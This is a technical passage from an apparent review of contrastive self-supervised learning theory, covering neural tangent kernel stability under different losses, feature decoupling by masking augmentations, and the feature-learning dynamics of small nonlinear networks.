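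Saunshi and colleagues found similar behaviour with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. With the standard augmentations, a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer had similar accuracy at similar losses. They then added a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image and survived augmentation. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their classification accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and kept its accuracy.

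It is less certain that ordinary augmentations fail to overlap. Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to match augmented views to their source images among 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of one class, and it was right on more than 99.5% of new views. But HaoChen and colleagues also expect almost no overlap within a training set. Their theory concerns the graph of all possible natural images, where chains of similar images may connect images of two very different dogs, and distinguishing 5,000 sampled images does not test for such chains.

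Later theory accounted for the model's architecture. HaoChen and Ma (2022) showed in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* that a model of limited capacity can recover the clusters that suit its architecture and ignore others, so the embedding can have far fewer dimensions than the data have clusters. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) starts from a desired representation instead and finds that the augmentations needed to learn it depend heavily on the function class. In the experiments of *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when positive pairs were not diverse enough, contrastive training failed to recover the structure behind the data at any sample size unless the model had suitable constraints.

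The stepwise kernel solution resolves the objection for its own loss because it shows which optimum training reaches. The four photographs illustrate this when the kernel equals 1 between views of the same photograph, 0.5 between different photographs of the same species, and 0 between species. Features that are constant within a species then have $\gamma=0.375$, and features that distinguish two animals of the same species have $\gamma=0.125$. A two-dimensional embedding therefore learns the species, even though no views overlap. The spurious embedding also has zero loss, but its squared norm is 10.7, compared with 5.3 for the species embedding.

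The quality of the learned embedding depends on the kernel. If the kernel gave 0.5 to photographs with the same background instead, the same dynamics would learn the background. Simon and colleagues identify the embedding but leave its accuracy on later tasks to future work, so their result does not guarantee that it is useful. The result also assumes training from very small weights without weight decay. In the experiment of Saunshi and colleagues, weight decay alone raised the two-layer network's accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5% at almost the same loss.

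## When very wide networks keep a fixed kernel

The kernel version of the stepwise solution applies to wide networks only if their NTK stays at its initial value throughout training. Whether it does depends on the loss as well as the width. One simple contrastive loss makes the kernel diverge at any width, but the kernel provably stays almost constant under the simplified Barlow Twins loss.

### Three conditions for a constant kernel

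The usual proof has three parts. The first bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of an output with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In the linear network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_m w_mv_mx$ with $M$ hidden units, the only non-zero second derivatives are $\partial^2f/\partial w_m\partial v_m=x/\sqrt M$, so the Hessian shrinks as the network gets wider. In nonlinear two-layer networks, its norm is at most of order $(1+R)/\sqrt M$ if the weights stay within distance $R$ of their starting point.

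The second part uses this to bound the change in the kernel. If the Hessian's norm is at most $h$, moving the weights by $R$ changes each gradient by at most $hR$. The kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so if their lengths are at most $c_0$, it changes by at most $2hc_0R$, which is of order $R^2/\sqrt M$ for large $R$.

Third, $R$ must not grow with the width. In the linear example with $M=10{,}000$ and standard normal starting weights, the kernel starts near 2 for $x=x'=1$. Moving the weights by $R=1$ changes it by at most about 0.03, but moving them by $R=100$ can change it by 3.8.

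The first two parts hold for any loss, but the third does not. In least-squares regression, the weights move at a speed of at most $c$ times the remaining error, so if the error decays as $e_0e^{-\lambda t}$, the total distance they move is at most $ce_0/\lambda$, whatever the width. Without a fixed target, the weights are not guaranteed in advance to slow down.

### Runaway growth with dot products

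Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, found a case where they never slow down. They used the simple contrastive loss without diminishing returns from the earlier linear analysis. For the linear network above, it is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac aM\Big(\sum_mw_mv_m\Big)^2,\qquad a=\frac1N\sum_nx_n(x_n^+-x_n^-).$$

The example uses data with $a>0$. Let $S=\frac1M\sum_mw_mv_m$ and $P=\frac1M\sum_m(w_m^2+v_m^2)$. The output is $\sqrt M\,Sx$ and the kernel is $Pxx'$. Gradient flow gives $\dot w_m=2aSv_m$ and $\dot v_m=2aSw_m$, and therefore

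$$\dot S=2aPS,\qquad \dot P=8aS^2.$$

With standard normal starting weights, $P$ starts near 2 and $S$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt M$. At first $P$ hardly moves and $S$ grows as $e^{4at}$, so $S$ reaches order one after a time of about $(\log M)/(8a)$. Because $P^2-4S^2$ stays constant, $P\approx2|S|$ once $S$ is large. Then $\dot P\approx2aP^2$, so $P$ reaches infinity in finite time.

With $M=10{,}000$ hidden units, $a=1$ and $S(0)=0.01$, the kernel grows by 1% by $t=0.66$, more than doubles by $t=1.2$, reaches ten times its initial size at $t=1.3$ and diverges at $t=1.32$. With a million hidden units and $S(0)=0.001$, it diverges at $t=1.90$. Anil and colleagues proved that for suitable data the kernel diverges before time $\log M$ with probability at least $1-25/\sqrt M$, which is positive only when $M$ exceeds 625.

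The same behaviour appeared in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The positive partners were random crops of the same image, and the negatives were other images. The kernel moved far from its starting value within a few epochs.

This contrastive loss can always fall further if the embeddings get longer. The dot product alone does not cause this, since the simplified Barlow Twins loss also uses products of unnormalised embeddings. Esser and colleagues note in their 2025 review that one finite-sample form of the spectral contrastive loss has the same defect. Its repulsion term leaves out the products between an input's own two views, so a network can lower the loss without limit by giving one input an ever longer embedding and all the others zero. Normalising the embeddings or penalising their length prevents this.

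### Cosine similarity

With cosine similarity, longer embeddings bring almost no benefit. Anil and colleagues used the form

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,x')=\frac{f(x)^\top f(x')}{(\|f(x)\|+\delta)(\|f(x')\|+\delta)},$$

where the small constant $\delta$ avoids division by zero. They proved that in one step of gradient descent, no weight in one layer changes by more than $\beta/\sqrt M$ times the largest weight in the other layer, where $\beta$ does not depend on $M$.

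The largest starting weight is at most of order $\log M$. After $t$ steps, with $t$ well below $\sqrt M$, each weight has moved by at most about $\beta t(\log M)/\sqrt M$. The number of weights is of order $M$, so the total distance $R$ is at most of order $t\log M$. Since the bound on gradient length adds another factor of $\log M$, the kernel changes by at most order $t^2(\log M)^3/\sqrt M$. For $t=M^{1/6}$ this is $M^{-1/6}(\log M)^3$, which tends to zero as the width grows. The same argument works for $t=M^a$ with any $a<1/4$.

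The guarantee is weak at realistic widths. With a million hidden units, $M^{1/6}$ is 10 steps and $M^{-1/6}(\log M)^3$ is still about 260, ignoring constants. The constant $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\delta$, and the theorem requires $M\ge\beta^3$, so halving $\delta$ raises the required width eightfold.

In experiments on MNIST, the change in the kernel fell roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, and in wide networks the kernel stayed nearly constant for longer than the theorem guarantees. In a smaller test with ten images and ten embedding dimensions, Anil and colleagues trained networks for 500 epochs and compared their embeddings with those predicted by the initial kernel. The difference was smaller for wider networks.

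Anil and colleagues leave open whether the kernel stays constant until convergence under cosine losses. The bound holds for $M^{1/6}$ steps, which grows with the width, but convergence could take longer. If wider networks needed $M^{1/3}$ steps to converge, the bound would cover a fraction of training that shrinks to zero as the width grows. The kernel could then diverge after the period covered by the bound, as it does in the dot-product example after staying close to its initial value for a time that also grows with the width.

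### Barlow Twins until convergence

In *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*, Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar closed this gap for the simplified Barlow Twins loss $\|C-I\|_F^2$ that Simon and colleagues had solved. Their network has one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^Mw_m\phi(v_m^\top x),$$

with a smooth, bounded activation $\phi$ such as tanh. The inputs have length 1, the weights start as independent Gaussians, and training follows gradient flow until the loss falls below a small tolerance. The proof needs two facts: that the weights move at a limited speed, and that training finishes within a time that does not depend on the width.

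1. The output weights grow slowly. Their total squared size changes at rate $8\,\mathrm{tr}[(I-C)C]$. Each eigenvalue $c$ of $C$ contributes $8c(1-c)$, which is never more than 2, so in $d$ embedding dimensions the rate is at most $2d$. The total starts at order $M$, so in a wide network the average barely changes, and this limits the size of the kernel's entries.
2. The embeddings stay bounded up to any fixed time $T$. The loss does not ensure this directly because it depends only on products of two views, so $f(x)$ could grow while $f(x')$ shrank. But with a bounded kernel, the total squared length of the embeddings grows at most in proportion to itself. Grönwall's inequality then limits it to an exponential that does not depend on $M$.
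3. With bounded embeddings and output weights, the loss gradient is bounded too. The weights therefore move at some speed of at most $\kappa$, and by time $T$ they have covered a distance of at most $R=\kappa T$.
4. The loss falls exponentially. It obeys $\dot{\mathcal L}=-u^\top Ku$, where $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training embeddings and $K$ is the NTK matrix for the training views. If the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ starts at $\lambda$ or above and stays above $\lambda/2$, then for $N$ pairs

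$$\dot{\mathcal L}\le-\eta\mathcal L,\qquad \eta=\frac{4\lambda\big(1-\sqrt{\mathcal L(0)}\big)}{N}.$$

The constants are chosen in an order that keeps the fourth step from assuming the proof's conclusion, that the kernel stays close to its initial value. First, $\eta$ determines a time $T$ by which the loss would reach the tolerance. The first three steps then give a speed limit $\kappa$ for that $T$ without assuming a constant kernel. Finally, $M$ is chosen large enough that a kernel change of order $(\kappa T)^2/\sqrt M$ cannot push the smallest eigenvalue below $\lambda/2$ before time $T$.

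The theorem proves that a sufficient width exists but gives no useful estimate of it. For example, with ten pairs, one embedding dimension, $\lambda=1$, an initial loss of 0.25 and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, we get $\eta=0.2$ and $T\approx51$. For tanh, the second step then allows the squared embeddings to grow by a factor of more than $e^{1200}$, so the proof requires an astronomically large width.

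Far smaller networks were enough in practice. Fleissner and colleagues trained tanh networks with one-dimensional embeddings on 10 to 1,000 MNIST samples, with widths from 10 to 10,000. With about 1,000 hidden units, the kernel hardly changed between initialisation and convergence. Networks of every large width took almost the same number of epochs to converge, as the theorem predicts, and their embeddings approached those of the corresponding kernel model.

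They also measured the change in the kernel for five-dimensional embeddings. The table gives this change relative to its value at width 50, and the last row shows how a quantity proportional to $1/\sqrt M$ would fall.

| Samples | $M=50$ | $M=100$ | $M=500$ | $M=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| $1/\sqrt M$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

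The measured change fell faster than $1/\sqrt M$, which is consistent with the theorem's upper bound. The change grew with the number of samples, and at width 1,000 it was 2.8 times as large for 100 samples as for 10.

### The initial loss must be below 1

The fourth step requires $\mathcal L(0)<1$. Otherwise, an eigenvalue of $C$ could be zero, and the loss might then stop falling before it reached the tolerance. The loss is the sum of $(1-c)^2$ over the eigenvalues $c$ of $C$, so if it starts below 1 and never rises, no eigenvalue can fall below $1-\sqrt{\mathcal L(0)}$.

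In one dimension, any $C$ between 0 and 2 satisfies the condition, but it becomes much stricter as the dimension $d$ grows. If all the eigenvalues start at the same value $c<1$, the condition is $c>1-1/\sqrt d$, so $c$ must exceed 0.9 when $d=100$.

Near-zero embeddings give $C\approx0$ and a loss close to $d$, so the stepwise regime lies outside the theorem for every $d\geq2$. In that regime the loss drops below 1 only during the last step, so the theorem could cover at most the end of stepwise training.

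Fleissner and colleagues believe that the condition is unnecessary, and their experiments did not impose it. They support this with a calculation for linearised training, in which the network is replaced by its first-order expansion in the weights. With $C=W\Gamma W^\top$ as in the stepwise solution, an eigenvalue $c$ of $C$ with unit eigenvector $b$ changes at the rate

$$\dot c=8(1-c)\,b^\top W\Gamma^2W^\top b.$$

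If all the eigenvalues of $C$ start between 0 and 1, none can decrease or exceed 1. The loss then decays at a rate of at least $16\mu c_{\min}$, where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest initial eigenvalue of $C$ and $\mu$ is the smallest non-zero absolute eigenvalue of $\Gamma$. Small initial eigenvalues are therefore enough for convergence, provided that $C$ is positive definite.

This shows that the linearised model converges, but not that the real network stays close to it. The resulting time bound is also loose. If the starting weights have size $\alpha$, then $c_{\min}$ is of order $\alpha^2$ and the bound grows as $1/\alpha^2$, whereas the learning times in the stepwise solution grow only as $\log(1/\alpha)$.

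Fleissner and colleagues also argue that rescaling the first layer of a wide ReLU network can bring the initial loss below 1 for any dataset, but this argument fails. With a single training pair, $C$ has at most one positive eigenvalue, and each of the others adds at least 1 to the loss, so the loss is at least $d-1$ whatever the width or scale. More generally, the argument relies on $C$ being nearly deterministic in wide networks, but $C$ remains random at initialisation because the network's outputs do.

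Even a constant kernel and a vanishing loss would not fully justify the stepwise solution. Fleissner and colleagues point out that the argument is only informal for weights that do not start aligned with the top eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. With weights of ordinary size, the network's initial outputs are not small, so they remain part of the linearised model and can affect which solution training reaches.

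### Deeper networks and other losses

The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, but both groups found similar behaviour with three hidden layers. With cosine similarity, the change in the kernel again fell roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, and with dot products the kernel again diverged. Under Barlow Twins, the kernels of deeper ReLU networks also changed less as width increased. Fleissner and colleagues also report a nearly constant kernel for simplified versions of VICReg and BYOL.

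In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which wide networks trained with supervised classification losses stay in the kernel regime, including that every class has strictly positive probability. Researchers had expected outputs to diverge under these losses and the kernel approximation to break down. The result does not carry over directly to InfoNCE, which is also a classification loss, because its target puts all the probability on one partner and its candidate classes are views that the network itself embeds. Since the review by Esser and colleagues, no proof seems to have appeared that the kernel stays constant until convergence for deeper networks or for other self-supervised losses.

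### What a fixed kernel can describe

Fixed features can still produce informative embeddings. Esser and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in the plane. The first coordinate has mean $-1$ in one class and $1$ in the other, with variance 1 within each class. The second coordinate has variance 3 and does not depend on the class. Over both classes together, the coordinates have variances 2 and 3, so a linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional bottleneck keeps the second coordinate, which is useless for classification.

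Now suppose that augmentation redraws the second coordinate at random and leaves the first unchanged. In the simplified Barlow Twins model, $\gamma$ is 2 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. The embedding keeps the first coordinate, which allows 84% accuracy. Training only selects between the two input features and never changes them.

For a kernel model trained with the simplified Barlow Twins loss or a regularised spectral contrastive loss, Esser and colleagues describe how to construct an augmentation that yields a chosen target representation, up to an affine transformation. The target must be a combination of the kernel's functions at the training points, and the relevant matrices must have full rank. But the construction requires knowing the target, and the augmentation acts on the kernel's features, so it may not correspond to any change to an actual image.

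Anil and colleagues examined this selection in contrastive networks with orthonormal output weights. For fixed hidden features, minimising a loss that is linear in dot-product similarities amounts to PCA on a matrix built from those features. For a modified cosine loss, they proved that $t$ steps of training change the corresponding matrix by at most order $t/\sqrt M$. On MNIST, a linear classifier performed about as well on embeddings from PCA on the initial matrix as on those from the fully trained network, so training the hidden layer added little.

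Collapse can occur even when the kernel stays fixed. Anil and colleagues showed that if two embedding coordinates start with identical output weights, the coordinates remain identical throughout training, at any width and whether or not the kernel changes. Random initialization avoids exact equality, but the example shows that whether an embedding loses dimensions also depends on the initial weights.

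### What a fixed kernel leaves out

Each hidden unit barely changes in the kernel regime, so the kernel description is of little use for studying the part of the network that researchers keep. If the hidden layer is the backbone and the output layer is the projector, inner products between hidden activations, averaged over the units, are nearly the same before and after training. A regularised linear classifier on the backbone would therefore gain almost nothing from pretraining.

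The ImageNet results of Grill and colleagues and of Chen and He show that self-supervised training greatly improves real backbones. A theory in which the backbone's features stay fixed can't explain that improvement, even if it describes the projector's output well. Direct measurements of how the NTK changes in trained ResNets separately test whether the kernel stays fixed.

Nor does great width by itself force the features to stay fixed. The result also depends on how the outputs and learning rates scale with width. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output of the linear network. With the factor $1/\sqrt M$ in front of the sum, the weights follow

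$$\dot w_m=-\frac{g\,v_mx}{\sqrt M}.$$

If the factor is $1/M$ instead and the learning rate is multiplied by $M$, the equation becomes $\dot w_m=-g\,v_mx$. Each weight can then move by an amount of order one, so the hidden features can change at any width. For deeper networks, *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) credits the Tensor Programs line of work with finding the corresponding scaling, which preserves feature learning in the infinite-width limit.

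## Feature learning in nonlinear networks trained with negative pairs

A theory with a fixed kernel can't describe how hidden features form. Theorists who study this usually create synthetic data by mixing chosen features with noise, then train a small nonlinear network on it and prove which features its hidden units learn.

### Sparse signal in dense noise

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, built each input as

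$$x=Mz+\xi.$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of $M$ are orthonormal and are the features the network should learn. Each entry of $z$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$, and is non-zero with probability of order $(\log\log d)/d$, so an input contains only a few features. The dense noise $\xi$ is Gaussian, with variance $\sigma^2$ of order $\sqrt{\log d}/d$ in each of the $n$ input coordinates. Because $n$ is a large power of $d$, the noise has a much larger norm than the signal.

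The noise is spread over $n$ directions, though. Along $M_j$ a present feature contributes 1 and the noise only about $\sigma$, which is 0.017 for $d=10{,}000$ if we set the unspecified constants to 1. A unit that looks in the right direction and ignores small values can therefore detect the feature easily. The network has one layer of such units, with the response

$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w\cdot x-b),$$

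which is zero whenever $w\cdot x$ lies between $-b$ and $b$.

The loss is InfoNCE with plain dot products, a stop-gradient on one of the two embeddings, and weight decay. As a stand-in for cropping augmentation, Wen and Li used a random diagonal matrix $D$ that keeps each coordinate with probability $\tfrac12$. The two views are $2Dx$ and $2(I-D)x$, so they share no coordinates.

### What masking does to the correlations

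A four-pixel example shows the effect. The only feature is $M_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is present in 10% of inputs, and the noise variance is 0.2 per pixel. We compare a unit with weights $M_1$ to one with weights $v=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which responds only to noise. Both units have $b=0$.

Without masking, the two views are identical, so the expected product of a unit's responses to them is the variance of its response. This is $0.1+0.2=0.3$ for $M_1$ and $0.2$ for $v$. If masking puts the first two pixels in one view and the last two in the other, the unit with weights $M_1$ responds with $z+\xi_1+\xi_2$ and $z+\xi_3+\xi_4$. The noise terms are independent, so only the shared $z$ contributes to the expected product. The unit with weights $v$ responds with $\xi_1-\xi_2$ and $\xi_3-\xi_4$, which are independent, so its expected product is zero.

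| Unit | No masking | This mask | Average over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature $M_1$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Dense direction $v$ | 0.2 | 0 | −0.025 |

With $n$ pixels instead of four, the averages become $0.1(1-1/n)$ and $-0.1/n$. In general, averaging over masks sets the diagonal of the input covariance matrix to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged. This removes noise that is independent across pixels, because such noise contributes only to the diagonal. A feature spread over many pixels mostly remains, because its contribution is almost entirely off the diagonal.

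The masking augmentation breaks the correlation of dense features between the two views but preserves the correlation of sparse features, so the network can lower its loss only through the sparse ones. Wen and Li call this feature decoupling. The result depends on the data model, since noise shared by neighbouring pixels would survive the masking and a feature confined to a single pixel would be lost.

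### Three stages of training

**The sparse subspace grows.** Wen and Li keep $b=0$ at first, so the two ReLU terms add up to $w\cdot x$ and the network is linear. The weights are still so small that the softmax gives all candidates about the same probability, and the negatives cancel on average. Growth is therefore driven by the covariance between the two views, the same matrix $\Gamma$ as in the stepwise kernel solution. Weights on sparse features grow exponentially, while weights on dense directions barely change. By the end of this stage, the sparse features account for at least half of every unit's squared weight.

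But all $d$ sparse features have nearly the same eigenvalue, so linear growth cannot separate them, and each unit is still a mixture of all of them.

**Units specialise.** The threshold $b$ now rises to $\sqrt{2\log d/d}$ times the length of $w$. For $d=10{,}000$ this is $0.043\|w\|$, while the typical weight on one feature is about $0.01\|w\|$, so most features cannot make a unit respond on their own. By chance, a few units start with a weight on one feature that just exceeds the threshold. Such a unit responds when that feature is present, and each response strengthens the weight. The chance that a given unit starts with such a weight on a given feature is roughly $1/d$, so the proof uses $d^{1.01}$ units, slightly more than the number of features.

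The threshold makes the proof harder because whether a unit responds depends on both signal and noise, so the noise becomes correlated with the signal again. Wen and Li show that the effect is small, but only because the first stage has already made the dense weights small relative to the sparse ones.

Once the embeddings are long enough for the softmax to separate the partner from the negatives, repulsion from the negatives balances attraction and stops the growth. Each unit ends up with large weights on a bounded number of features, and for every feature, at least one unit has a large weight on that feature alone. A linear model on these embeddings needs only about $d^{1.001}$ labelled examples to predict a label that is a linear function of $z$ or the sign of one.

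In one step, Wen and Li raise the thresholds by hand instead of having the network learn them. They leave open how gradient descent would raise them, but report that thresholds rise on synthetic data of this kind and fall without augmentation.

### Training without augmentation

If the two views are identical, the loss still becomes very small, but the embedding of $x$ is almost parallel to the embedding of its noise $\xi$ alone. Regression on $z$ then fails no matter how many labels are available. (For classification, the corollary has accuracy tending to zero. This must be an error for chance level, since reversing the answers of such a classifier would make them nearly all correct.) The embeddings stay spread out but represent noise, much as in the signal collapse that Ren and colleagues described.

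The linear stage shows why dense noise dominates without masks. The growth rate is then $\mathbb E[z_j^2]+\sigma^2$ along a sparse feature and $\sigma^2$ along a dense direction. Both rates include the same $\sigma^2$, so the ratio of sparse to dense weights at any given moment is the same as with masks, but masks let the weights grow for longer. Dense noise differs in every input, so it identifies the inputs very well. Without masks, once the dense weights are large, the loss is nearly minimized and growth stops, long before the sparse weights have caught up from their tiny initial share. Masks prevent the network from using the noise to identify inputs.

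This argument requires $\sigma^2$ to be much larger than $\mathbb E[z_j^2]$, which is true only when $d$ is very large. With all constants set to 1, the ratio is 1.4 at $d=10{,}000$, so we can conclude little from the theorem about problems of moderate size.

### Comparison with kernel and linear methods

Wen and Li contrast their result with the NTK approach but prove no lower bound for kernel methods, so they do not show that a fixed kernel would fail on this data. Their quantitative comparison is with linear regression on raw inputs, which needs a number of labels that grows with $n$ and can reach $d^{100}$.

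Even a linear method given $M$ would have trouble with noise. Suppose the label is the sum of the entries of $z$, and $d=10{,}000$. The sum of the coordinates $M_j\cdot x$ equals the label, which has variance 2.2, plus noise with variance 3.0. Setting every coordinate below 0.1 to zero before adding removes nearly all of this noise, because 0.1 is almost six standard deviations of the noise in each coordinate. A linear encoder trained with the same masks could complete the first stage, but it cannot apply this threshold.

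### Evidence from image networks

To see whether real networks behave similarly, Wen and Li trained a Wide-ResNet and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations. Without augmentation, the visualised features looked meaningless and the representations were dense. Cropping alone produced some recognisable features but left mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion gave clearer edges and shapes and better separated clusters. It also made units in AlexNet's second to fifth layers respond to fewer images.

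This fits feature decoupling well. Two crops of a photograph have the same overall colour, so cropping can't decouple it, but colour distortion can. Networks trained with labels had sparse responses under every augmentation, and their features were more colourful. However, the evidence consists of visualisations and histograms, which do not measure the correlations that the theory is about.

### Many optima from one nonlinearity

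Wen and Li rely on units that start near different features. Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, asked more generally when units can reach different end points in training. In the simplest setting there is no augmentation, the batch is large, every pair of inputs has equal weight in the loss, and each unit's weights have length 1. Training then maximises the variance of each unit's output separately.

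For a linear unit this variance is $w^\top\mathrm{Cov}(x)w$. Almost every starting point leads to the top eigenvector, so adding units adds nothing. For a ReLU unit, write $\tilde x$ for the input after gating, equal to $x$ if $w\cdot x>0$ and to zero otherwise. The dynamics are

$$\dot w=(I-ww^\top)A(w)\,w,\qquad A(w)=\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x).$$

The matrix now depends on $w$, and many different vectors can each be the top eigenvector of their own matrix.

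Suppose every input is one of three orthogonal patterns, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All linear units converge to the same direction, up to sign, and respond to the three patterns with 0.78, −0.60 and −0.19. A ReLU unit aligned with one pattern gates out the other two, so its gated input varies only along that pattern. Each of the three patterns is a local optimum, and units with different starting weights can converge to different ones.

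In a second example the patterns occur independently and can appear together, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance is the identity, so a linear unit has no preferred direction. If a pattern is present with probability $q$, the input that passes through a ReLU unit aligned with it has variance $(1-q)^2$ along the pattern and $q$ along every other. The pattern is the top eigenvector only if $(1-q)^2>q$, or $q<0.382$. As in the model of Wen and Li, the nonlinearity favours features that are usually absent.

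An eigenvector of this kind attracts nearby weights if the gap between the two largest eigenvalues exceeds a measure of how fast $A(w)$ changes with $w$. Tian derived a smaller upper bound on that measure for pair weights resembling those of InfoNCE than for equal ones, and suggested that InfoNCE therefore has more optima. This comparison does not account for how unequal pair weights also change the gap.

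Tian conjectures that large networks do well partly because they collect more of these optima. Variety can also arise without nonlinearity. The claim that linear units all learn the same direction assumes fixed pair weights, but in InfoNCE the weights depend on all the units together. Ziyin and colleagues found full-rank minima for linear encoders.

### Which patterns a second layer favours

Real inputs contain more patterns than are useful. To study which ones a deeper network learns, Tian divided the input into separate patches, each with its own hidden units, and put a linear layer on top. If the hidden units are linear too, all the units on one patch receive gradients along the same line, so they cannot specialise, however many there are.

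With nonlinear units, the top layer influences what the lower one learns. Suppose that a hidden variable with two values, such as day or night, describes the whole input, and that the patches are independent once its value is known. With one unit per patch, the weights $w_k$ on patch $k$ follow

$$\dot w_k=(I-w_kw_k^\top)\big(s_k^2A_k+\delta_k\Delta_k\Delta_k^\top\big)w_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the average gated inputs under the two values, and $s_k^2$ and $\delta_k$ are non-negative numbers. The second term pulls the unit towards the pattern that best distinguishes day from night, an effect Tian calls global modulation.

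Patterns that are useful at the global level thus take priority in the sense that the extra term enlarges the set of starting weights that lead to them. Tian proved this under a further assumption about the form of $A_k$, but did not prove that these patterns are learned earlier. The proof also assumes that the top layer always converges instantly and that there is no augmentation. Without augmentation, learning would fail in Wen and Li's setting, where dense noise could identify the inputs, but Tian's examples contain no such noise.

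Tian's experiments used sequences of ten tokens. A template fixed five positions and left the rest random, and two sequences from the same template formed a positive pair. When templates could use several different tokens at each position, ReLU networks with more units than tokens recovered those tokens better than linear networks did, and adding units helped. When templates could use only one token at each position, linear networks did better. InfoNCE did better than a quadratic loss throughout.

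The ReLU networks also ignored tokens that occurred only at random positions, which Tian attributes to global modulation. Feature decoupling would predict the same result, because the random tokens were drawn separately for each member of a positive pair and so were uncorrelated between the views. The experiment therefore can't separate the two explanations.

### Which moments decide what a unit learns

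Because these results depend partly on chance, we need a theory of where a randomly initialised unit ends up. Meng and Wang (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Nonlinear Contrastive Learning Model in the High Dimensional Limit*, derived one for a single unit. Their inputs contain a few hidden features, each multiplied by a random variable $c$, and Gaussian noise of variance 1 in all other directions. Training maximises the product of the unit's outputs for two views and rescales the weights to a fixed length after every step. It uses no explicit negative pairs.

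As the number of weights goes to infinity, with the learning rate $\epsilon$ fixed and a new batch of $B$ inputs at each step, the random path of the weights becomes predictable. Their distribution follows a partial differential equation. If weight decay is the only regularisation, it is enough to track the cosine between the weights and each feature, using one ordinary differential equation per feature.

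Take one feature, a unit that squares its input, and no added augmentation noise. With $m_2$ and $m_4$ for the averages of $c^2$ and $c^4$, the squared cosine $Q$ follows

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=8\epsilon(1-Q)Q\big[3(m_2-1)+(m_4-3)Q\big]-\frac{16\epsilon^2}{B}Q\,\big[15+O(Q)\big].$$

The first term is the average gradient, and the second is the effect of noise in the batches. Random starting weights in high dimension have $Q$ close to zero, and there $m_4$ drops out. The unit can start to learn the feature only if

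$$m_2>1+\frac{10\,\epsilon}{B}.$$

At $\epsilon/B=0.005$, a feature with variance 1.1 is learnable but one with variance 1.04 is not. Meng and Wang proved that for any smooth activation function, only the hidden variable's second moment matters at this point, though the threshold depends on the activation.

Higher moments matter once $Q$ has grown. Meng and Wang compared a Gaussian feature of variance 1.2 with a feature of variance 1.1 and a larger fourth moment, 6.05. The second feature has the same moments as a variable that is zero in 80% of inputs and $\pm2.35$ in the rest. The unit always learned one feature and discarded the other, and the second had the larger basin of attraction despite its lower variance. The equation for a single feature suggests why. If we ignore batch noise, the Gaussian feature grows faster at first, but the second overtakes it once $Q$ exceeds about 0.17. Variance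 therefore determines whether a feature can be learned, and higher moments influence which of the learnable features the unit learns.

In this model the unit learns the feature even though the background noise reaches both views unchanged. Wen and Li proved the opposite for identical views. The results differ more because of the loss and the weights than because of the data. Memorising noise can't minimise Meng and Wang's loss, and the fixed length of the weights keeps noise weights from growing without limit, so a direction with slightly more variance has time to become dominant.

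Here, independent augmentation noise in the two views makes the gradient more variable and the learned feature less accurate, while negatively correlated noise of moderate strength improves accuracy. Wen and Li's masks have a similar form. Because $2Dx=x+(2D-I)x$ and $2(I-D)x=x-(2D-I)x$, the mask subtracts from one view whatever it adds to the other.

### Unequal features and mismatched pairs

Wen and Li assume that all features are equally common. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and put a simplified attention layer in front of the hidden units. Training again goes through three stages, but rare features grow more slowly. If the most common feature is twice as frequent as the rarest, the number of units guaranteed to specialise in a given feature falls to $m/d^4$ for a network of $m$ units, and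 one unit may combine as many as order $d^{3/4}$ features. These are bounds, so the network may learn rare features better than this.

According to the theory, temporarily switching off the smallest units during training should make inputs with rare features produce larger gradients. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, this raised accuracy from 74.2% to 81.3%. The accuracy gap between common and rare classes barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.6 points, so better learning of rare features is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain. On CIFAR-100, the gap narrowed from 7.1 to 4.4 points.

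Liao and colleagues draw the noise independently for the two views, so they assume decoupling in their data model instead of relying on augmentation to achieve it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, studied a case where decoupling fails. They trained two ReLU encoders together, one for images and one for captions, and let some captions omit a feature of the image or mention an irrelevant one that tends to accompany it, such as the price of a photographed car. The irrelevant feature is then correlated across the pair, and Sun and colleagues proved that units learn it mixed with the true one. Training on better captions, generated by a model fitted to a small set of clean pairs, separates the two features.

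### Giving up the constructed data

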